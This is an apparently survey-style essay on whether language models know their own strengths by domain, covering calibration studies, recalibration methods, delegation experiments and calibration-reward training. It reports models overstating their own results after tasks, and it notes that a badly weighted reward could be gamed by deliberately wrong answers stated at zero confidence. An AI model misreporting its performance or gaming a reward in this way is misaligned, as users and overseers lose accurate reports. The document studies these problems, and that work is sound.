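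Some apparent failures of self-knowledge may be grading errors. On a word-sorting task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted an accuracy of 0.80 and scored zero. The grading program searched the model's output for the exact answer string, so it could have marked a correctly sorted list wrong because it had commas between the words. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.93 on the same task, which makes a formatting problem more plausible than Sonnet being completely unable to sort words.

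### What the sample sizes allow

*LADDER*'s headline scores come from single sessions. Each session has 50 questions spread over 20 subjects, so there are two or three answers per subject, and an accuracy calculated from two answers can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

Take a subject in which the model's true accuracy is 0.93, and suppose the model claims exactly 0.93. With two answers there are three possible outcomes:

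- Both are right, with probability 0.865, and the claim misses by 0.07.
- One is right, with probability 0.130, and the claim misses by 0.43.
- Neither is right, with probability 0.005, and the claim misses by 0.93.

The expected error of this perfect claim is about 0.12. A claim of 1.00 would have a lower expected error, 0.07, because it exactly matches the most common outcome. Measuring absolute error on tiny samples therefore rewards exaggeration. GPT-5.5's average error per session was 0.14, most of which could have arisen even if every claim had been correct.

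Pooling the sessions reduced GPT-5.5's shape error from 0.106 to 0.042. But the pool contains only 25 different questions per subject, and repeating them gives little information about the rest of the subject. With 25 questions and a true accuracy of 0.93, a perfect claim would still miss the measured accuracy by about 0.04. That is close to the shape error of GPT-5.5's claims and not far below the 0.051 of a flat claim. For the strongest models, the test can therefore hardly distinguish perfect knowledge of their strengths from none.

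The results for weaker models are more informative. For Qwen2.5-7B, claiming the same accuracy for every subject gave an error of 0.129. At an accuracy of 0.60, the random choice of 25 questions would produce an error of only about 0.08, so the model's accuracy does differ between subjects. Its claims did not reflect those differences.

The MMLU-Pro comparison has only 15 questions per category, so the differences in GPT-5.5's accuracy between categories may be due to chance. Chance alone would make accuracies based on 15 questions vary by about 0.09, and GPT-5.5's varied by about 0.07 across the ten categories. GPT-5.5 gave its second-lowest estimate, 0.70, for physics, where it got all 15 right, and its highest, 0.82, for business and psychology, where it got 12 of 15, but this may not mean it misjudged its relative strengths.

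Yin and colleagues also tried predicting results on new questions, which is what a user needs. For six versions of Qwen, they used the first four questions in each subject to predict accuracy on the next four. Only one version's prior claims were a better predictor than the average accuracy on the first set. Accuracy on four questions per subject is a very noisy target, but the result agrees with the rest of the study.

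### Giving the model its own results

Models can report their accuracy once someone has measured it. All 18 models repeated their scores correctly when Yin and colleagues put the scores in the prompt. Three models each received a list of about 400 of their own answers, marked right or wrong, and two of them worked out their accuracy by subject almost perfectly. The average error was 0.011 for GPT-5.5 and 0.005 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with 0.165 for the small Qwen2.5-7B.

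Models can learn much less about their strengths from ordinary conversation than from test results. In the main sessions, a simulated user replied to each answer, sometimes with a correction but often with just a follow-up question. Fixed rules for classifying these replies found a clear verdict on only 5% to 16% of a model's answers. With this history, the models' estimates were on average 0.07 further from the truth than without any history. A long chat in which the user seems satisfied is therefore a bad reason for a model to revise what it says about its competence. A developer who has test results by subject can put them in the prompt, and the model's statements about its strengths will then be as good as the tests.

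### Self-knowledge or general knowledge about AI

A model may correctly identify its weak subjects using only general knowledge of what is hard for AI. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, September 2026) tests for this by comparing each model's predictions about itself with predictions from sources that have no special information about that model.

The study covers nine kinds of behaviour, most of them forms of misconduct such as lying under pressure. The part on competence, called Capability, measures a model's accuracy in each MMLU subject, using 20 questions per subject. The researchers used 34 of the 57 subjects to choose their prompts and reserved the other 23 for the final test. They ran nine models, three of them in two reasoning settings, and calculated the correlation between predicted and measured accuracy across the 23 subjects. If the predictions were the same for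 every subject, they counted the correlation as zero.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's claim about itself, from a description of the subject | 0.06 |
| The same question about capable AI agents in general | 0.10 |
| The model's choice of the stronger of two subjects, over many pairs | 0.29 |
| The model's estimates for itself after seeing the exact questions | 0.43 |
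| The same estimates for capable AI agents in general | 0.40 |
| Other models' estimates for themselves after seeing the questions, averaged | 0.62 |
| Other models' measured accuracy, averaged | 0.83 |

Claims based on a subject's description were almost unrelated to the model's performance, which fits *LADDER*'s finding that flat claims do about as well. Having the model compare two subjects at a time worked better than having it give percentages, so comparison is the better choice for a user who has only a list of subject names.

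Seeing the questions helped most. The model estimated its chance of answering each one correctly, and the researchers averaged these estimates within the subject. This is close to collecting item-level confidence before the model answers. Blandfort and Pawar treat Capability as a special case for a related reason. To predict its Capability score, a model has to predict its answers and also judge whether they are true, while predicting how often a model will give in to pressure only requires predicting its answers.

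The gap between 0.06 and 0.83 would probably narrow on fresh questions, though hardly by enough to change the conclusion. As in Cacioli's atlas, all the models answered the same questions, so an unusually hard sample in one subject lowered every model's score. This made other models' results better predictors of the target model's accuracy without improving claims based on the subject's name. Averaging also raised the 0.62 for other models' estimates by removing much of their random error. Individually, those estimates correlated with the target model's accuracy at 0.40, barely below the 0.43 for its own.

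### Controls for general knowledge

Blandfort and Pawar's comparisons can serve as controls for any claim about domains.

The simplest test is to ask the same question about AI in general. If "How would a capable AI agent do on these questions?" predicts a model's results as well as "How would you do?", the model's answer about itself contains no detectable self-knowledge. On Capability, the two correlations were 0.40 and 0.43. A model might answer the general question by imagining itself, so the researchers rewrote the instructions to avoid the word "you" before the final question and ran both versions on five of the nine evaluations. Removing the reference to the model itself still made no detectable difference when the model saw the exact items.

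A second control scores each model's claims against other models' results. If the claims reflect self-knowledge, they should fit the model's own results best. Blandfort and Pawar also asked six models about one another by name, using the subjects reserved for development. On average, the models described themselves no more accurately than they described each other (0.16 against 0.15). All five other models predicted Llama 3.3's strong and weak subjects better than Llama 3.3 did.

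Researchers can also give the same evidence to another model and compare the predictions. When models received their own measured accuracy in other subjects, their predictions for the remaining subjects had a correlation of only 0.10 with their actual accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.19 with the same records, so the models had no advantage in interpreting their own.

Finally, a researcher can test whether a model's claims match its strengths relative to other models. This means subtracting the other models' average score in each domain from the model's own score, then correlating the differences with its claims across many domains. Suppose other models average 0.90 in law and 0.60 in chemistry, and the model under test scores 0.80 and 0.75. If it claims to be stronger in law than in chemistry, it is correct. But it scores 0.10 below the other models' average in law and 0.15 above it in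 chemistry, which someone choosing a model for chemistry work needs to know.

Because models mostly find the same subjects hard, it is difficult to detect self-knowledge in the capability evaluation, and failing to find it there is weak evidence that models lack it. The other evaluations provide stronger evidence of a lack, because models differ far more in some of those behaviours. Averaged over all nine evaluations, predictions for the exact items correlated with behaviour at 0.24 when the question was about the model itself and 0.28 when it was about AI in general. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison by model size, frontier models' reports about themselves were not detectably better than those of smaller models. Fine-tuning on a model's own record brought only narrow gains.

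Models did give higher estimates when asked about their own accuracy than when asked about that of AI in general. Given only the subject descriptions, they underestimated their own accuracy by 8 points on average, and that of AI in general by 15. This difference in overall level wouldn't help a user decide which subject to check.

### How many graded answers an estimate is worth

If a model's claim about its own strengths mostly reflects general knowledge about AI, another model might be able to make the same claim. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (Shan, Yang and Zhao, 2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 to estimate how other AI systems would score on a benchmark. Claude saw each system's name, a few public facts about it and some sample questions, but none of its answers.

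They express the quality of an estimate as the number of graded answers that would do equally well. Someone who has seen n random answers from the system, k of them correct, can estimate its accuracy as

(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

This formula gives 0.5 with no answers and 0.8 with seven right out of eight. An outside estimate is worth n answers if n is the smallest number of answers at which the formula's expected squared error is no larger than the estimate's.

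On 277 combinations of system and benchmark from a forecasting competition, Claude's estimate was about as informative as four answers, with a 90% interval from 0 to 10. Its typical error was 0.17, compared with 0.20 for always guessing 0.5. On 400 combinations from benchmarks downloaded later, the typical error was 0.13 and the estimate was as informative as eight answers.

Nearly all of this knowledge came from knowing the system's identity. In a smaller sample, hiding the name, provider and release date cut the value of the estimate from seven answers to one. Claude could correctly order 82% of pairs of systems from their names alone, and adding the full description barely changed that. Claude was much worse at judging which questions were hard. On four of five large benchmarks, its estimates explained 69% to 91% of the differences between systems, but its difficulty ratings explained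 only 7% to 42% of the differences between questions.

Claude's estimates contained more than a general ranking of systems. When Shan and colleagues predicted each score from the system's results on other benchmarks, adding Claude's estimate removed 42% of the remaining squared error. But the baseline was weak because they had sparse data on most systems. Also, a good estimate of a system's score on one benchmark doesn't guarantee a good ranking of its competence across fields such as law, history and chemistry.

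The advantage shrinks for systems released after the estimating model's training cutoff. GPT-4.1 ordered pairs of older systems 21 percentage points better than a rule that prefers the newer release, but for systems released after its cutoff, it did 4 points worse than the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the rule by 8 points on systems released after its cutoff, but the gain came from ranking Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems against everyone else's. Within those two groups, it did no better than the rule.

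Models describe themselves poorly, perhaps partly because a model's main training data normally end before anyone has published its test results. At best, the data include information about its predecessors.

A small test can replace a model's claim about accuracy. If a model's true accuracy in chemistry is 80%, an estimate from 20 graded answers has a typical error of about 9 percentage points, which is smaller than the error of Claude's outside estimates in either set. However, 20 answers per field are far too few to separate fields that differ by only a few points.

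### Estimates before and after a task

People can usually judge their test results better after taking the test than before. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a 2025 study by Trent Cash, Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues that tested whether chatbots improve in the same way. People and four language models answered trivia questions, predicted the results of American football games and the Academy Awards, and identified hand-drawn sketches. Both groups estimated their scores before and after.

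People and models both tended to start out overconfident. People's estimates then became more accurate, while the models, if anything, became more overconfident. Google's Gemini was the most extreme. It predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had identified more than 14. A user could not have told from these estimates that Gemini was the wrong model for the task. ChatGPT, with GPT-4, identified 12.5 on average, about as many as people did.

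Average confidence that matches accuracy can again hide poor discrimination. In *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie (2024) found that ChatGPT's average confidence in its football predictions was close to its accuracy. But neither the chatbots nor the people were much good at giving higher confidence to the predictions that came true.

All these models are at least two generations old, and the sketch task gave them little feedback to learn from. The same tendency appears in somewhat newer models working on long tasks. Barkan and colleagues had ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic fix bugs in real software, with up to 70 actions per task, and asked each model after every action how likely it was to succeed. The newest models were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so.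 Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling their successes from their failures after submitting their work than they had been at the start.

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming jobs in a row, chosen so that it could do about half of them. The model saw the outcome of every job it accepted before estimating its chances on the next. Several models lowered their estimates after seeing failures, but every model was still overconfident on the ninth job, with an average estimate above 50%.

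One possible reason is that producing an answer makes a model more confident in it. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) tested asking a model for only its confidence on a set of questions, then separately for its answers. This reduced overconfidence on MMLU and a set of graduate-level science questions, and made confidence respond more to difficulty. Someone who wants a model's estimate for a field can similarly show it typical questions and collect its estimates before it answers any.

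Models can also be tested on limits they set themselves. In *Line of Duty*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) asked five models to write some tasks they could do and some they could not, and later gave each model its own tasks to attempt. At best, a model's behavior matched its first verdict 80% of the time. When the limit concerned expertise or computing difficulty, the models mostly erred by declining tasks they had called feasible. Because the test measures consistency rather than accuracy, a model that always claimed it could do chemistry, always tried, and always got it wrong would score perfectly.

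## Using confidence to decide when to rely on a model

A user who knows the chance that an answer is right can work out whether to accept it. Suppose that accepting a right answer gains 1 point, accepting a wrong one costs 3, and rejecting an answer neither gains nor costs anything. If p is the chance that the answer is right, the average value of accepting it is

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

If a right answer gains G and a wrong one loses L, accepting an answer with probability p of being right has an expected gain of pG − (1 − p)L. This is above zero only when p is above L ÷ (G + L), so the user should accept answers above that threshold and reject the rest. The threshold is 75% when a wrong answer loses three times what a right one gains, and 90% when it loses nine times as much.

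The threshold also depends on the alternative to accepting the model's answer. With the original stakes, suppose a specialist can always supply the right answer for a fee of 0.2 points. Rejecting the model's answer is then worth 0.8 points, so accepting it is better only when 4p − 3 is more than 0.8, which means p must be above 95%.

### Why each field needs its own threshold

The rule requires the actual probability that an answer is right, which may differ from the model's stated confidence. Suppose that when a model states 80% confidence, it is right 85% of the time in law and 55% of the time in chemistry. A user who relies on the stated confidence will accept answers in both fields, because 80% is above the 75% threshold.

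| | Law | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 80 | 80 |
| Share right | 85% | 55% |
| Average value of accepting | 0.85 − 3 × 0.15 = +0.40 | 0.55 − 3 × 0.45 = −0.80 |

After 100 such answers in each field, the user has gained 40 points in law and lost 80 in chemistry, and would have done better without the model. Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem if both fields share it. With a threshold of 80 or below, the user still accepts the chemistry answers that lose points, and with a higher one, the user also rejects the law answers that gain points.

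### Recalibrating in each field

By grading some of the model's answers in each field, the user can learn what its ratings mean there and convert new ratings into realistic chances. Researchers call this recalibration. Three methods are common:

- Histogram binning replaces each rating with the share right in its bin.
- Isotonic regression also uses the observed shares, but it merges neighbouring ratings wherever the higher one has the lower share right.
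- Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b.

The curve in Platt scaling is

corrected log-odds = a × (log-odds of the stated confidence) + b

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). A stated 80 has log-odds of 1.39. If a is 1, a b of 0.35 turns 80 into 85 for law, and a b of −1.19 turns it into 55 for chemistry. On these curves, a real chance of 75% corresponds to a stated 68 in law and a stated 91 in chemistry, so those are the two thresholds. A rating of 100 has infinite log-odds, so the user has to lower it slightly first, for example to 99.5.

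### How many graded answers this takes

Suppose the user looks only at graded answers with ratings near 80. If the model's true accuracy on these answers is 55% in chemistry, the user needs about 24 of them to bring the margin of error down to 20 points, just enough to tell 55% from the 75% threshold. If its true accuracy in law is 85%, only 10 points above the threshold, the user needs about 49. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) requires at least ten answers in each histogram bin, which prevents the worst mistakes but can leave a margin of about 30 points.

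Small errors near the threshold do little harm, since each percentage point changes the expected value of an answer by only 0.04 points. A user who wrongly accepts answers with a 72% chance of being right loses an average of 0.12 points on each.

Platt scaling needs fewer answers at any one rating because every graded answer helps fit the curve. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) explains that scaling methods need few examples but make the remaining error hard to measure, whereas histogram binning needs more examples but makes that error measurable.

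Studies disagree about how well isotonic regression works on small samples. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found it unstable and got the best results from Platt scaling in five of six comparisons. But Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested small open models on maths questions and found that isotonic regression often worked with as few as 50 examples. The number needed varied with the difficulty of the questions.

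In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to read a question and another model's answer and estimate the chance that the answer is right. On answers from four models it had not seen in training, its expected calibration error was between 21 and 30 points. Recalibrating on 100 graded answers from each model cut this to 7 or 8 points with Platt scaling and 5 or 6 with isotonic regression.

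A reasonable plan is to grade 50 to 100 answers per field, using questions as hard as the ones the user will ask, then try both methods and compare them on further graded answers. Borrowing a correction from another field is risky, since Ma and colleagues found that corrections often transferred in one direction between two datasets but not in the other. A published domain profile can't replace this grading, because the profiles of single models are unreliable.

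### What recalibration cannot do

Recalibration removes bias, but Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps the answers within a field in the same order of confidence, so it cannot change the type 2 AUROC for that field. Hayes and colleagues showed this with 1,953 answers from seven models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Platt scaling cut the ECE of the models' verbalised confidence from 30 points to 3, while AUROC stayed at 0.610. The recalibrated confidence ratings had a Brier score of 0.232, hardly better than the 0.25 a model would get by stating 50% every time.

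Isotonic regression raised AUROC slightly, to 0.644. This can happen when answers with a higher confidence rating are correct less often than answers with a lower one, because the method merges the two ratings and turns wrongly ordered pairs into ties. Correcting each field separately can also raise the pooled AUROC by moving chemistry answers below law answers. Neither effect gives the user new information about which chemistry answers are wrong.

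The two made-up models from the opening example, each with 90 right answers out of 100 in law and 60 out of 100 in chemistry, show how much a user gains from sensitivity. Suppose each accepted right answer earns 1 point and each accepted wrong answer loses 3. Model A gives every answer in a field the same confidence, so even after recalibration the user can only accept or reject a whole field. The user does best by accepting all the law answers, for 90 − 30 = 60 points, and rejecting all the chemistry answers. With Model B and the correct threshold for each field, the user can accept every right answer and no wrong ones, for 90 + 60 = 150 points.

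When sensitivity is low, the user needs a different signal. The separate model built by Hayes and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.863 on the same 1,953 answers. Part of that score may come from recognising hard benchmarks, since the answers came from 20 benchmarks and that model could identify each answer's benchmark. But the separate model also ranked right answers above wrong ones on questions that only some of the seven models got right, so it must use the answers too.

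### Keeping the more confident half

A user can keep a fixed share of answers, starting with the most confident, instead of setting a threshold. Cacioli did this with the four small models that answered 5,000 trivia questions. He ranked each model's answers by token probability and kept the top half. The last column below shows his results with the stakes of 1 and 3 applied.

| Model | meta-I2r | Accuracy, all answers | Accuracy, top half | Points per accepted answer |
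|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.300 | 47.8% | 74.0% | −0.04 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.263 | 58.4% | 82.8% | +0.31 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 0.151 | 62.7% | 80.1% | +0.20 |

Selection improved all three models, by amounts ranging from 17 percentage points for Gemma-2 to 26 for Llama-3-8B-Base. With Mistral-7B-Instruct included, the four models ranked in the same order by improvement as by meta-I2r, the share of uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes. But the model that improved most was still not worth using at these stakes. A user choosing between models should compare their accuracy after selection, which also depends on each model's initial accuracy.

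The link with meta-I2r is weaker evidence than a perfect rank correlation suggests. Less accurate models have more room to improve. Perfect confidence would have added 48 points for Llama-3-8B-Base but only 37 for Gemma-2. Ranking the models by room to improve gives nearly the same order as ranking them by actual improvement, except that Mistral was less accurate than Llama-3-8B-Instruct but improved less. The improvement and meta-I2r are also calculated from the same answers and confidence values, so they are bound to be related.

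Cacioli reports the improvements only for all topics together. Some of the benefit may come from dropping questions on hard topics, which wouldn't help someone who asks only about science. Meta-I2r was lowest in science and technology for all four models, so selecting answers by confidence would probably help less there, but nobody has measured this directly.

### Letting the model decide

A user can also leave the decision to the model. This works only if the model's choices follow its confidence and its confidence is realistic. Barkan and colleagues tested both conditions on programming tasks.

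Their experiment with 1,140 Python tasks tested only the models' confidence estimates. The prompt told the model not to solve the task yet and warned that a wrong prediction could have serious consequences. The researchers switched off extended reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate. Every model was overconfident, but most had some sensitivity. More capable models did not generally have a higher AUROC. Only the Claude models improved steadily with general capability, and most of them still scored lower than several GPT and Llama models.

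In the experiment with nine programming jobs in a row, models decided whether to accept each job. An accepted job earned $1 if the code worked and lost $1 if it failed, so a model that cared only about average profit should have accepted any job with a chance of success above 50%. The researchers ran 512 such series, drawing the jobs from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. Half the jobs were solvable, so accepting every job would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of $0.50 per job offered.

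GPT-4.1 hardly changed how many jobs it accepted as failures accumulated, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the jobs by the fifth offer, and its profit rose even though its AUROC did not. Average profit per job is

0.5 × (share of solvable jobs accepted − share of unsolvable jobs accepted)

Suppose a model accepts 94% of the solvable jobs and 85% of the unsolvable ones, and earns $0.045 per job. If it becomes more cautious and accepts 60% and 40% instead, its profit more than doubles to $0.10 per job, even though its ability to tell solvable jobs from unsolvable ones, measured by d', stays at about 0.5.

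Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the decisions made sense given each model's own estimates. They grouped the jobs by how much money the model had made so far, and found the cut-off in its estimates that best separated accepted jobs from declined ones in each group. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all the decisions, and were consistent with preferring more money and avoiding risk. So the decisions were roughly rational, but they were based on estimates that were too high.

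The test of rationality was fairly easy to pass because each model wrote its estimate and then its decision in the same reply, so it could easily make the two agree. When Ghosh and colleagues asked small models for ratings and decisions separately, the two barely agreed. The rationality test's prompt also told the models to decline any job they weren't confident about, so some of their apparent risk aversion may come from that instruction.

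Newer coding agents have the same problem. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult software tasks and had the same models estimate the chance of success, both before the work began and when reviewing the finished code.

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
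| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

With so few tasks, the differences between the two AUROC columns could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewing models to look for bugs first, which lowered their estimates. For GPT, the estimates fell by 11 points on successful tasks and 12 on failed ones, so the instruction only reduced bias. For Gemini and Claude, they fell further on failed tasks than on successful ones. That would be a gain in sensitivity, but neither difference was statistically significant.

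Platt scaling cut GPT's ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, though that figure is probably too optimistic for new tasks because it comes from only 100 tasks. Even a perfect correction would not make the estimates very useful with an AUROC of 0.58. Most of them would end up fairly close to 35%, so a user who needs a 75% chance of success would almost never rely on the model.

Both studies cover only coding, so neither compares fields. In the job experiment, the original models had all solved the same tasks and failed the same tasks, so a model could also do well just by knowing which tasks are hard for language models in general. A useful extension would mix law and chemistry jobs to test whether failures in chemistry make a model more cautious only in chemistry.

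### Acting on confidence without reporting it

In the delegation game from *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025), a model can answer each hard question or pass it to a teammate, and never has to state its confidence. The goal is for the two to get as many questions right as possible. The prompt shows which of 50 earlier questions the teammate answered correctly. Wrong answers carry no penalty, so the model should answer whenever its own chance of being right is higher than the teammate's accuracy.

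Ackerman ran the game on science questions and factual questions, each in multiple-choice and short-answer form. He correlated the choice to answer with whether the model had got the same question right in an earlier test. A model could delegate just because a question looks hard, so he removed the effect of visible clues such as topic, length and human ratings of difficulty. Many models still had a positive correlation, but the highest among 17 models and four sets of questions was 0.3. The choice to answer correlated more strongly, up to nearly 0.5, with the spread of the models' earlier token probabilities, so some models act on something related to those probabilities even when their answers are often wrong.

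This did little to improve the results. A pair benefits from delegating only if it scores higher than its better member would alone. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 achieved this, by 5.4 points on multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on short-answer factual ones. Visible clues often influenced the choice as much as the model's earlier results did, and nearly 30% of the clues that predicted delegation were misleading. For example, several models delegated more when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions.

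A poor threshold for delegating can also hide some of a model's sensitivity to whether it will answer correctly. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the game, found that eight of 11 models improved on their earlier accuracy on the multiple-choice science questions, but only two did on the short-answer factual questions. The two sets differed less in how strongly the models' choices to delegate correlated with their earlier correctness. GPT-4o delegated too little to benefit, while Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet delegated too much.

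If the prompt doesn't say how confident the model must be to answer, the model's own threshold may be far from what the user needs. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B was as likely to answer as to abstain when its confidence was 38.6%. If that confidence were accurate, and a correct answer gained 1 point while a wrong one lost 3, accepting such an answer would lose about 1.5 points on average. Users who let a model abstain should therefore state the stakes in the prompt, and use graded answers to check that the model changes how often it abstains when the stakes change.

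Ackerman found no significant difference between factual and reasoning questions, but the game can't show whether models know which fields they are strong or weak in. His analysis treats topic as a visible clue and removes its effect, so if a model delegated every chemistry question because it is weak in chemistry, the analysis would not count that as self-knowledge. A researcher could test for this kind of self-knowledge by giving the model a teammate who is equally accurate in every field and checking whether the model delegates most in its weakest fields, controlling for other models' accuracy.

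## Whether training for honesty improves self-knowledge by domain

Honesty training is meant to make a model state its beliefs truthfully, admit ignorance or report its uncertainty accurately. Whether a model trained this way also describes its strengths and weaknesses correctly depends on which of these behaviours the training rewards.

### Sincere and wrong

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time in law and 60% in chemistry, but its own estimate is 85% in both fields.

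- If a developer trains it to state what it believes, it will stop claiming 99% to impress the user and say 85% in both fields. That is truthful, but it is 25 points too high in chemistry.
- If a developer trains it to decline when its estimate is below 70%, it will still answer every chemistry question.
- If a developer trains it to report accurate confidence, the training compares its stated confidence with marked answers. Only this kind of training directly penalises the mistake about chemistry.

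A model can be sincere and still be wrong about its competence. Training for sincerity makes its statements match its beliefs, but gives it no information about how many chemistry questions it gets wrong.

A model can also decline to answer a question and still report some confidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) describes a test that instructed models to report zero confidence whenever they declined. Models differed far more in the confidence they stated when declining than in their calibration error on real answers. Pooling refusals with answers would therefore partly measure how well each model follows that instruction.

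*Abstain-R1* (2026) reports, by domain, the effects of training a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to decline questions. Before training, the model rarely declined general-knowledge questions. Afterwards, it declined more often and handled refusals better in most domains, and it was more cautious by design in safety-sensitive ones. But the test mainly measures whether a model recognises questions that have no proper answer as posed. A model can do this well in chemistry and still get ordinary chemistry questions wrong without noticing.

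### What a new confidence scale can change

Training can lower calibration error without improving a model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It may only teach the model to rescale its stated confidence, for example by writing 70 where it used to write 90 and 50 where it used to write 80.

If higher old confidence always maps to higher new confidence, as with Platt scaling, the answers keep their order and type 2 AUROC does not change. This holds within each field, and also across fields if they all share the same mapping.

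The bias does change, but one scale can't correct two fields that need different corrections. Suppose the model used ratings of 90 and 80 equally often in both fields:

| | Law | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 55% |
| Average confidence, old scale | 85 | 85 |
| Bias, old scale | +5 | +30 |
| Average confidence, new scale | 60 | 60 |
| Bias, new scale | −20 | +5 |

The average size of the bias has fallen from 17.5 points to 12.5, but the model is still equally confident in both fields, so its bias is still 25 points higher in chemistry than in law. Any other single scale would leave the same gap. Better self-knowledge by domain would appear as a higher AUROC within a field, or as average confidence that follows accuracy more closely from field to field.

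### A reward for the true probability

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the answers with high rewards more likely. The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as an answer the model knew, and the model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward.

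Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from this reward. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. If the model states a confidence of q, as a probability, it earns 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If the answer's chance of being right is p, the average reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

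The term (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p, so the model scores highest by stating the true probability. The remaining term, p², is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model gains nothing by choosing a worse answer.

The point for correctness is essential because, with the Brier score alone, a model could get the maximum by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a version with adjustable weights for correctness and calibration, which has the same problem if correctness has too little weight. When correctness gets a quarter of the weight, a deliberate error stated at 0% scores higher than any real attempt with less than a two-thirds chance of success. When it gets half or more, a real attempt always scores at least as high as a deliberate error.

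The reward also favours sensitivity. Suppose half the questions have a 90% chance of success and the other half 30%. A model that can tell them apart and states those figures receives an average reward of 0.45, while one that states 60% every time receives 0.36. The same reasoning applies to a model that is stronger in law than in chemistry. But this is only an incentive, and the *Guide* warns that limited data, imperfect training and unfamiliar questions can leave a model miscalibrated.

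### How well the reward works

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense. For comparison, they trained one copy of the same model with the ordinary reward and another as a classifier to judge the first copy's answers.

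| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward and classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The fairest comparison is with the ordinary reward, because accuracy is nearly the same. RLCR reduced calibration error and also raised AUROC from chance to 0.69, which an increasing rescaling of the confidence scores could not have done. Some of that gain may come from detecting missing evidence in the prompt rather than from assessing the model's own abilities, because the researchers had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions.

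The gain in AUROC on the other sets is better evidence, since the model wasn't trained on them. Its calibration error on those sets was still 0.21, which Damani and colleagues acknowledge is high. These figures are averages over six sets, so the training could have done little or made things worse on one or more of them.

The training data also matter. When the researchers trained on maths instead, RLCR's AUROC on other subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.52 for the ordinary reward. A short warm-up on written analyses of uncertainty raised RLCR's AUROC to 0.66 but cut its accuracy on those subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

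RLCR partly teaches the model to state information it already had. In the model trained with the ordinary reward, the average probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, slightly higher than that of RLCR's stated confidence. On the other datasets, its AUROC was only 0.60. Asking this model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered its HotpotQA calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, a much smaller improvement than RLCR's reward produced.

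A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), keeps this combination of correctness and Brier score and also uses the confidence the model expresses while reasoning.

### Teaching a model how consistent it is

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written examples. They made the examples for GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B from each model's own answers:

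1. Ask the model the same question many times.
2. Find its most common answer and the share of attempts that agree with it.
3. Convert that share into a confidence value, using how often answers with similar agreement turned out to be right.
4. Train the model to give the common answer and that confidence value in a single attempt.

The training questions came from MMLU-Pro, a set of school maths problems and trivia. On new questions from the same sources, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.67 on MMLU-Pro, from 0.53 to 0.77 on school maths and from 0.75 to 0.86 on trivia. Accuracy hardly changed, so greater knowledge does not explain the gains.

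The calibration gains might be smaller in ordinary use. GPT-4.1-mini's calibration error on the maths problems fell from 0.75 to 0.06, but an overconfident model can have an error of 0.75 only if it gets at least three-quarters of the questions wrong. That is surprisingly poor for this model on school maths, so it probably had to answer without writing out its working.

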